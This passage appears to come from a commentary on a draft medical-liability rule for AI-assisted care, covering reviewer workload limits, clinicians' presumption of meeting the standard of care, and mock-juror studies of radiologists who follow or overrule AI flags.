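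The rule about overloaded reviewers is unusual because it accounts for the possibility that a signature is worthless. But Nonalgorithmic's account mentions no limit on how many outputs a reviewer may check. A hospital could work one out by planting known errors among the prescriptions and finding the workload at which its physicians begin to miss more of them. Without such a measurement, a court would probably set the limit after a patient had been hurt.

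Under the draft, a clinician who acts on a wrong output would also be presumed to have met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. Whoever controls a system that acts before review could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider, and no agreement with the state could waive that liability.

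Liability may also change how reviewers behave. Nonalgorithmic summarizes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. Reviewers who expect this have a reason to accept an AI's warnings even when they look wrong, which would produce more false alarms. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms cut the share siding with the patient to 48.8%, so a hospital that measures its system's false alarm rate may also protect reviewers who overrule it.

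In a second study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Recording an independent judgement first takes reviewers more time, but it may reduce the legal risk as well as the AI's influence.
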